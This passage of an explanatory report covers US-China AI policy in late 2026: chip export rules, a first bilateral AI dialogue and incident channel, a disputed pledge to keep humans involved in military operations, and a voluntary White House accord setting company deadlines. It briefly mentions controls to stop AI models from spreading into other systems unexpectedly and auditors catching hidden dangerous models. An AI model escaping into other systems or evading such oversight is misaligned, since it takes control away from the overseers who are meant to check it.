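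The policy had become less strict by late 2026. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a licence, but placed few orders because they were trying to build their own. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saw this as a choice of independence, and thought the companies were probably many years behind in chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes closer scrutiny of exports to several countries and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The closer scrutiny could also delay countries that have no quarrel with the United States.

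### What governments had adopted by December 2026

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks. At the end of that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold another exchange about AI's risks and benefits by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

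Bessent expected the United States and China to use the next round of talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but names no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

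TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, or what counts as a major operation. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel. A quick explanation through a working channel might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the channel wouldn't give either side the other's technology. Bessent said the agreement did nothing to end the competition, and that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

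Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. At home, his government relies on a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* lists the deadlines the companies accepted. By 31 December 2026, they must form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will keep their models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, they must have minimum standards for these controls, and an independent board committee must have met to review compliance.

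An auditor might notice a company hiding a dangerous model, which would protect people in other countries as well as Americans. But none of these deadlines requires a company to share its models or profits, or to wait for anyone behind it. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
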